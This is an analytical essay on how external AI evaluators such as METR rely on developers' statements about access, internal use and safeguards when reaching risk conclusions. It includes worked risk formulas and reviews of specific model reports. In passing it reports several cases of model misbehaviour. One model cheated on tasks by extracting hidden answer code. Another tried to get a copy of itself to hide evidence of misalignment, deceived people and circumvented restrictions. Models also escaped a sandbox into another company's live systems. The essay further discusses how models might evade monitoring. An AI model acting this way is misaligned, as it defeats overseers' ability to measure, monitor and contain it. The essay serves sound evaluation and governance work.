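# How outside evaluators' conclusions about AI risk depend on what developers say about access and safeguards

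## What must an evaluator be told about deployment, and why can tests not show it?

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and several let outside organisations test them too. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its risk assessments. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models scheme against the people overseeing them; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most readers take a short judgement from evaluators' work, for instance that a model poses little risk of catastrophe. A risk conclusion is a published judgement about how likely a serious harm is.

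Evaluators base their conclusions about risk partly on tests and partly on the developer's word about who will be able to use the model, what its own staff use it for, and which protections will be running. A deployment premise is a statement about access, use or protections that evaluators assume is true when they reach a risk conclusion. If the premise is false, or stops being true, the conclusion may no longer follow, even though every test result behind it is still valid.

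### What an evaluator receives

METR's (2026) assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, drew on both testing and information from the developer. METR had access to the finished model through an API, a connection for sending the model requests and receiving its answers. It also had a safeguards-off version, a copy without the blocking measures, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, along with updated answers to a questionnaire. METR could run experiments on the models, but it had to rely on OpenAI for the questionnaire answers.

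In other arrangements, evaluators rely more on what the developer tells them, or not at all. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with a developer. The other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement and so used no private statements from the developer. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument that the risk from its models is acceptable. The more familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and which often describes the outside evaluations too.

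A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. Until this year, nearly all outside evaluation was done remotely, and most published conclusions about risk come from that period.

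### Scores and conclusions

A risk conclusion is a claim about what is likely to happen in the world, and a model's score on a set of tasks under stated conditions can be a poor guide to that. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

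METR regarded none of these scores as a robust measurement, and they varied more than twentyfold depending on how it treated the cheating. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

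Conversely, a model can reach a warning level while evaluators still conclude that risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. A judgement like that has to be based on something other than the threshold.

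### What the risk depends on

How dangerous a model is in practice depends on roughly five things: what it can do, what it tends to do, who can use it, which other systems it can reach, and what would stop a harmful attempt. Suppose a model is good at breaking into computer systems. If the developer offers it to the public through a chat product with a filter, the main concern is criminals who can get round the filter. If only a few vetted security firms have it, there are far fewer potential attackers, though a stolen account matters more. If the developer runs it as a coding agent on its own network, with passwords to live servers, serious harm can happen without any outsider being involved. The model would get the same score on a hacking benchmark in all three settings.

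RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, describes this as a difference between a model and a system. A system is an application built around a model, with an interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a context of use. One model can underpin many systems with different risks. Even a modest change to the system can matter. UK AISI suggests further testing when a developer links a released model to new tools such as web search, or lets customers fine-tune it (adjust it with further training on their own data).

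Tests give evidence mainly about what a model can do and what it tends to do. The evidence about tendencies is weaker, since a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Tests can also give some evidence about safeguards. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process in which companies assess capabilities and then mitigations, and it sees a role for outsiders in both stages. An outsider can attack a filter and report how long it held, but the attack doesn't show how many of the company's products have that filter switched on.

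### Three kinds of premise

Some deployment premises are about who gets access, such as "only vetted security firms will be able to use the model." Others are about how the company uses the model internally, such as "our staff do not rely on it for critical safety work," or about which safeguards will be in place, such as "a filter will block requests for help with making pathogens."

Premises about access describe the deployment scope, meaning who can use a model, through which products, and for what. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the strategies open to a developer, and notes that different levels of risk may call for different ones. The most permissive option is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A conclusion that assumed controlled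 access would then be in doubt, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any outside release. Some writers keep the term for models that only the developing company can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that limit, because a company may also give a publicly available model privileged work: writing its research code, generating training data, maintaining its core infrastructure. They have a point. Customers and staff may be using the same model, but the staff's copy can have permissions that no customer's copy has. Their proposed disclosures give a fair picture of what an outsider would need to hear:

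- which tasks the models do, and how long they run without a human steering them
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- which uses the company prohibits
- roughly how many employees have access, and at what level of seniority

A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure meant to prevent or catch harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, vetting of accounts, or monitoring of what a model does. Safeguards overlap somewhat with access and internal use, since vetting accounts also narrows access, and monitoring the company's own agents is also part of internal use. The overlap matters little as long as the evaluator knows which statement the conclusion depends on.

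### Present facts and plans

Deployment premises also differ in the time they describe. "The model has no permission to manage access controls" describes the present, so someone with the right login could check it today by opening the settings. An outside evaluator seldom has that login.

When a developer tells an evaluator that a model will go only to vetted partners, it is describing a plan, so there is nothing yet to check. The developer may believe it completely and put it in writing. Months later, it may release the model more widely because a rival has released something comparable, a large customer has asked for access, or the safety team has built a better filter and decided in good faith that wider release is now acceptable. The evaluator's premise would then be false even though nobody had lied.

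The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires developers to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used". Logs could confirm the account of past use. An evaluator has to judge expected use from the developer's intentions and whatever it knows about how well the developer has kept to earlier ones.

Present facts also go out of date. Risk conclusions usually look ahead, often by several months. The fact that a model lacks a permission in November supports a conclusion about the following spring only if nobody grants the permission over the winter. A conclusion about the future that rests on present facts therefore assumes that the company plans to leave things as they are. Developers rarely state this plan, and evaluators can easily miss the assumption because the premise reads like plain fact.

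### Why a connection to the model does not help

An evaluator that sends ten thousand requests through an API learns how the model responds to them. The responses don't show how many other customers have accounts, whether an engineer last week gave the company's internal copy permission to change passwords, or whether the monitoring that covers one team's agents also covers the next team's. Asking the model wouldn't help, because it can't reliably see the company's customer list or server settings.

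Testing a model with its safeguards off helps measure its ability but gives no evidence about the safeguards. If the safeguards are on, the evaluator learns how the filters on its own account behaved during the test. It has to hear from the developer whether the same filters run on every product and will still be running after the next update.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues find in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most outside evaluations have consisted of testing through an API. Such testing doesn't show what tasks the company gives its models, what permissions they have, or who or what is watching them. A developer could build a replica of its internal environment for outsiders to test, but the evaluator would have to trust that the replica was accurate, and internal systems change constantly. When a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026,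 he found weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents. METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to spot at least one of them.

METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar view. It worried that future models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour only because they had become better at evading the monitoring system. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this is happening, because that takes deep access to internal systems. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking developers to let outsiders assess their deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as the models themselves.

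That kind of access would help a great deal with present facts but much less with plans. An evaluator working in the developer's offices could read the launch memo and talk to the people who wrote it, and would then know that the plan exists and that they intend to carry it out.

### Use before release

The habit of testing a model just before launch comes from ordinary products, where the danger is mostly to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples, and explains that powerful AI can also do harm before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent working inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. A test shortly before launch comes too late for these dangers, and withdrawing the model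 from the public afterwards does not undo an earlier theft.

In January 2025 this argument was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) took the breach as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover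 every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm.

Internal use can last a long time and involve much of the company. Anthropic has said that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. An evaluator who receives a model a few weeks before launch may be assessing one that the developer's staff have already used for months, with permissions the evaluator has never seen. METR tried to allow for this in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, and started the projection 60 days early in case OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally. METR had not measured how long any such use had lasted, and could only have learned this from OpenAI, because no test of the model would have shown it.

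## How does a statement about deployment change a risk conclusion?

A risk pathway is a particular route by which a model could lead to serious harm. For example, a criminal might get help with a pathogen from a public chatbot, or a coding agent inside an AI company might switch off the software that monitors it. Evaluators usually list the pathways, judge how likely harm is along each one, and ask whether the total risk is tolerable. Their assumptions about deployment affect these judgments and sometimes determine which pathways they list.

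### What a model can do and what it can reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, distinguishes a system's capabilities from its affordances, which are the tools, permissions and other opportunities it has to affect the world. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has, and its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could get to from there. The paper's example is GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers on its own but could do so with a web browser, by finding an online calculator.

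Sharkey and colleagues count a system's tools, its guardrails and the number of people using it as affordances, so the term covers all three kinds of deployment premise. More affordances don't change a system's absolute capabilities, but they widen what it can do in practice and so raise the potential harm. Testing a version with its safeguards off is mostly an attempt to measure absolute capabilities, and the evaluator has to learn the affordances from the developer. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of any proposal to change them.

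### Four ways a premise lowers the estimate

Some statements about deployment let an evaluator rule out a risk pathway altogether. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, for example, outsiders cannot download the model and train away its refusals. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview set aside external pathways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the premises this may require, such as that the weights are safe from human thieves, or that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. Nobody then estimates the risk from the excluded pathway, so if the premise later fails, the evaluator has no earlier figure to adjust and must start that part of the work from scratch.

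Other premises are about limits on access, which reduce the number of people who could use a model to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the American policy institute CSIS, describes capability testing as a way to find out what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, and access determines which actors can use the model. Vetting users reduces their number and tends to exclude the people most likely to want to do harm. Access also affects the safeguards, because after release a much larger pool of people can look for ways around the filters, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some of them mean no harm but publish a trick that a criminal then uses.

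When a model is open to the public, evaluators may discount the harm by the share of attempts that safeguards stop. If the filters stop 95% of attempts, one in twenty gets through, and the estimate falls to a twentieth of what it was. This is a simplification, since someone who fails on Monday can try again on Tuesday. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat safeguards in their misuse paper as a cost in time. They write the yearly risk as

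R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t will succeed, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards change p(t). Suppose a novice would need five weeks with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting round the filters takes another three. The novice now needs eight weeks for the same chance, and many would give up before then.

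A premise about deployment can also limit what the model can reach. An agent can't alter a payroll system it has no way of reaching, however skilled it is. These limits matter most inside the company, where the worry is often about the agent's own actions. But they depend on the model's abilities more than they seem to. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that can communicate only through a terminal read by researchers, and that persuades them to give it internet access. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account. A weaker model in the same environment might have stayed inside. The premise can therefore become false as models improve, even if no one changes a setting.

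### An invented example

Here is a simple calculation with invented figures. A developer has a model that gives a would-be attacker a 10% chance of success per attempt when nothing blocks the request. The developer will tolerate an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. The estimate is a product of four numbers:

expected successes a year = users × chance that each attempts misuse in a year × success rate × share of attempts not blocked

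| Deployment (invented) | Users | Yearly chance that each attempts misuse | Success rate if not blocked | Share blocked | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0% | 0.00002 |
| Public, strong safeguards | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Public, weaker safeguards | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Public, no safeguards | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

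With 200 vetted users, the expected number of successful misuses is 5,000 times below the limit of 0.1 a year, even though nothing blocks a request. A public release multiplies the number of users by 5,000 and the chance of misuse by ten, which raises the expected number to one a year without safeguards. The release is therefore acceptable only if safeguards stop at least 90% of attempts. Stopping 95% would reduce the expected number to 0.05, while stopping 80% would leave it at 0.2, twice the limit.

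The model's success rate is 10% in every row. An evaluator who reran the capability tests after each change would get the same score each time, so the score would give no reason to revise the risk conclusion.

### Finding the load-bearing premise

A load-bearing premise is one that would change the conclusion if it were false. An evaluator can test for this by replacing the premise's value with a false but believable one, recomputing the result, and checking whether it crosses the limit.

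For the vetted release, the developer's headcount could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the total would still be tiny. But the conclusion depends on the accounts staying with the people the developer vetted. One determined criminal with a stolen account, making a single attempt a year, would add 0.1 expected successes and use up the whole allowance.

For the public release at 95% blocking, the total is half the limit, so the conclusion fails if any one of the four numbers worsens by more than a factor of two. That would take more than two million users, a success rate above 20%, or safeguards that let through more than 10% of attempts instead of 5%. A drop in the blocking rate from 95% to 89% would be enough. The blocking rate could probably change fastest, because one widely shared trick can defeat the filters for everybody at once, whereas two million users take time to sign up.

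How much the safeguards matter also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, which nobody can measure well. An evaluator who judges the filter correctly can therefore still misjudge the risk. If the true yearly chance of an attempt were one in 10,000, ten times the guess in the table, the safeguards would have to stop 99% of attempts to meet the limit. If it were one in a million, the public release would just meet the limit with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues get such inputs by surveying experts on the threat, and call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

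Simple multiplication also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the developer doesn't respond to them. In their 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues reject a similar formula, in which each of n systems has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe and the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One of their reasons is that a developer may notice a failed attempt and respond, for instance by tightening controls or withdrawing the model. In one of the misuse paper's simulations, the filters suddenly fail completely, but the risk takes three months to pass the limit because each novice still needs a long time to do harm. A developer that reliably reacts within one month would stay under the limit. This argument adds an assumption about how fast the company will act, and it fails for any attack that takes only a few days.

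### Where the premises get written down

Several of these papers propose that developers set out their whole argument in a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that British regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and that the standard definition ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". So a safety case for a reactor in one place does not automatically cover the same reactor somewhere else.

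*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. Assumptions about deployment belong in the scope, which covers who can access the model, how, and with which safeguards. The sample entries include an AI assistant that flags suspected violations to a member of staff, and access for anyone with a free online account. These entries show which changes by the developer would make the argument no longer apply.

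Most of the detailed claims in the misuse safety case of Clymer and colleagues support the statement that risk stays below the limit if the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures. The conclusion also depends on a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for this claim is the developer's own procedural commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The developer itself can remove them at any time. The red-teaming (paid attempts to defeat the safeguards) does not support the claim that they will stay in place.

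Even a careful case relies on some things it does not prove. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates what a case assures from what it relies on. In its worked example, a company called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent. The case covers RobotCorp's configured copy of the agent, and relies without proof on the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent, the wider network, the company's corporate functions and the law. Such a list would be useful for any evaluator to publish, because it identifies the premises that nobody has checked.

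Developers don't always describe deployment in enough detail for readers to test whether a risk conclusion depends on it. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clear structure but list missing details. The case did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory or guardrails. It applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams this covered, or whether it extended to all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail.

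### Conclusions that need few premises

Google DeepMind's case was an inability argument, which makes the simplest kind of claim, that the model cannot do a given thing. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a diamond that may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, or because the robber is in jail. If the robber is an infant, it doesn't matter where the diamond is or who is guarding it, but jail only helps while the door stays locked. They call the second kind of reasoning a control argument, and it depends on premises about deployment throughout.

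To make an inability argument, a developer first works out how someone could cause harm with the model, or how the model could cause it alone. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer and easier stand-ins for steps toward that harm, and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning meant to bring out the ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out this sequence for cyberattacks. If the argument works, it should hold even if the developer publishes the weights and drops every restriction. In the invented example, the developer would show that the success rate is practically zero, so expanding access from 200 people to a million should not change the conclusion.

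Even a claim that a model is unable to do severe harm depends on premises about deployment. The testers must be at least roughly as good as attackers at finding dangerous uses, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that testers largely lose their advantage if the weights become public. The model must also stay incapable while people use and modify it. Sometimes the claim also assumes something about the model's surroundings. Google DeepMind reasoned that an AI under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. The reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment. Neither involved stealth, only access to a privileged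 system and a failure of ordinary controls. The risk therefore depended more on which systems the model would be allowed to access than on what it was unable to do.

### Why inability is getting harder to show

A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt or tool might have worked. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats whether an ability is absent as a statistical test of whether the success rate lies below some safety threshold. If a model fails every one of n independent trials, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failures in a row. How low a rate the evaluator needs to rule out depends on how many attempts to expect, and that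 number depends on how the model is deployed.

With weak models, a wide margin made up for this. Evaluators didn't need 3,000 trials to see that GPT-2 would not cause a catastrophe. The margin shrinks as models improve, which is why Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments weak on scalability. They thought a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

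Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to measure its ability any further, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest answer available to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which could still mean a probability far above very low. Five respondents initially gave some other answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months with no credible report of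 it substantially automating a risky field of science, which METR could cite only because the model had already been released.

The conclusion covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, and Anthropic has since built stronger models. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which its policy defines roughly as twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, using the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from that version. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues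 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Once a model gives real help with something dangerous, the developer has to argue from safeguards and restrictions, which is where Clymer and colleagues begin their misuse case. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments will also fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because the developer can no longer show that its red team is as resourceful as the model. The developer would then have to argue that the model could do harm but reliably won't, and that claim would hold only under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case.

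## Which deployment statements have published model evaluations relied on?

Evaluators seldom publish a full safety case for a model, so readers have to gather the deployment statements an evaluation relies on from tables, footnotes and notes on method. These are easiest to find in METR's reports. In the summer of 2025, METR began asking developers to fill in a written "assurance checklist", and it has since published summaries of some answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's first answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

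### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports METR's tentative conclusions from a three-week evaluation of the reasoning version of GPT-5. METR thought the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage later AI development, or replicate on its own (gain and keep the resources to run independently of humans). METR added that these conclusions held with some margin and would probably still hold after some further development.

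The same document pairs METR's key assumptions with examples of what OpenAI told METR. The examples concern training and whether OpenAI knew of evidence against METR's results. For instance, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no internal tools that would drastically improve performance. None of the examples covers who would have access to GPT-5 or what OpenAI's staff would use it for.

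This hardly matters for two of the conclusions, because METR argued that the model wasn't capable enough to pose those risks. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. A model that fails half of two-hour tasks is a long way from automating a research laboratory, whoever is using it. The conclusion about sabotage depends more on what the model can access, since a fairly weak agent can still do damage if it has the right permissions.

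METR did consider internal use, noting that the best time to act on a significant risk would already have passed when it received the model. It addressed this by including a margin for further development in its conclusion. In the system card, OpenAI describes that margin by capability, as an improvement no greater than the step from o3 to GPT-5. A footnote in METR's next report on an OpenAI model shows that there was a second condition: "no meaningful risk-relevant changes to model affordances or architecture". Affordances include tools and permissions, so the margin also depended on how OpenAI deployed the model. If OpenAI had given an equally capable successor unrestricted access to its live servers, METR's forward-looking conclusion would not have covered it, and someone who had read only the system card's summary of the margin could not have known that.

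METR also came to see this way of defining the margin as circular, because promising low risk as long as models improve by no more than a given amount leaves open when they will have improved that much. In its next report, METR defined the margin as a period of time instead.

### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for two dangers: very fast automation of AI research, and independent replication. It called the model a low-risk incremental improvement with no risk-critical changes to its affordances. This time METR printed five key assumptions together with OpenAI's supporting statements, and two of those statements were about deployment inside the company:

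- OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation functions.
- OpenAI did not let the model access or perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true for its assessment. It had little time to check them. It sent its questions on 5 November, received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November, and gave OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. In between, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model METR was testing and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.

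Both statements are vague, even if accurate. "Some human oversight" could mean that an engineer approves every command or that somebody reads a sample of the logs once a month. The published summary does not define "critical" either, though METR had more detail than it included.

METR's conclusions about research automation and replication would probably have survived even if the deployment statements were false. METR used the statements to support a narrow assumption, that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. If the model had been running OpenAI's own evaluations, it could have tampered with the evidence that METR was using as a cross-check. But METR had other reasons to trust its results. They agreed with the trend and with other benchmarks, and METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included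 the model's reasoning. METR also estimated that the model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half an hour, and this unreliability makes a sophisticated deception less likely.

METR left the general question of sabotage inside OpenAI out of this report because a convincing answer might need much deeper engagement with the developer. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's internal agents could undermine its safety work will therefore find little in the report beyond the two unverified statements.

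### How earlier internal use became a number

To forecast OpenAI's models over the following six months, METR resampled its time-horizon data many times. Each resample gave a plausible growth rate and current time horizon for OpenAI's models. METR projected each one forward as if OpenAI had reached the current level 60 days earlier, to allow for internal use. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

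A simplified formula shows what the 60 days contribute:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t + L) / d)

Here H₀ is the current time horizon, t is the number of days ahead, L is the head start from internal use, and d is the time horizon's doubling time in days. METR's result for the model lay between two trends, with doubling times of about seven months and about four months. A 60-day head start raises the forecast by about 22% if the doubling time is seven months and by about 41% if it is four months.

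METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its conservative upper bound. On the four-month trend, the estimate would have risen from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours if internal use had begun another ten weeks earlier. That is a modest change, and only OpenAI knew the actual timing.

METR chose the 60-day figure for the head start before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that, in its view, justified the 20-hour bound with more confidence. Readers cannot tell whether the true head start was longer or shorter than 60 days. METR also did not say what time horizon would have led it to stop calling the risk low, so outsiders cannot work out how long a head start would have overturned its conclusion.

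METR regarded even 20 hours as low-risk mostly because models at that level would still be unreliable. They would fail about half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash game by playing it, or writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of tic-tac-toe. METR expected the tasks they could do 80% of the time to be about four times shorter. To make researchers ten times faster, a model would need to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight, because in some areas checking its code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents also tended to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

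That argument also depends on a premise about internal use. It assumes that a company's engineers check the code, or at least that the code is too unreliable for them to stop checking it. A developer that checked less would get closer to a tenfold speed-up but would take on more risk.

### How later measurements compare

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 soon set a new record on METR's measure, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the statistical upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. But the forecast was about OpenAI's models, and the closest later comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol.

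METR published its report on Sol on 26 June 2026. Given METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have been using a model of that ability internally by about 27 April, so Sol is a fair test of a forecast for April. Under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, Sol's time horizon was a little under the forecast's worst case. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours and METR did not consider the measurement robust, so the result doesn't establish whether the forecast held.

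In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement, so public models may have passed the 20 hours that METR had used as a conservative ceiling for the spring. That month, METR judged catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but it could no longer point to a wide gap in ability and drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

For Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to the main claims in a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, a wider exercise on internal use earlier in the year. METR's report on Sol mentions the updated answers but does not reproduce them, so readers cannot see which statements METR took on trust, as they can in the Codex-Max report.

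The deployment premises that METR describes are in a passage about misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use. In some, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. It had also tried to deceive people or get round restrictions at a higher rate than before. METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour, which suggested that it would also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power.

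This reasoning depends on OpenAI's internal monitoring being as extensive as METR understood, and on OpenAI passing on what it found. METR could not check either through an API. If the monitors had covered only some of the company's agents, METR could have received the same list of incidents and been equally reassured. The argument also weakens as models get better at hiding, as METR warned.

These premises probably did not decide METR's overall judgement of Sol. METR held that, at least for current models, limited ability was a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment, and it based its conclusion about automated AI research on ability. The statements about monitoring would matter much more for a model whose abilities were no longer limited enough to be reassuring.

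### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

By September, METR (2026) was evaluating internal use itself. It asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

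Such tests can partly answer the question about Opus 5.5's effect, although the effect also depends on how Anthropic's researchers divide their work with the model and how much computing power they have. The tests reveal very little about whether Anthropic's research had already accelerated, because that depends on months of work inside the company. METR had filled the same gap with a figure of 60 days in the Codex-Max forecast.

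METR said it did not intend to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) draws conclusions on both subjects. On research, it states that the model remains far from substituting for Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. That may well be right, but results can be consistent with a conclusion without confirming it. METR said in the same document that it was not checking the thresholds, and the internal measures were Anthropic's own.

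Anthropic kept its assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low and referred readers to its August risk report. The conclusion about a model released in late September therefore depends on the August argument, including any assumptions it makes about how Anthropic uses its models. The METR reviewers of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from Anthropic's report.

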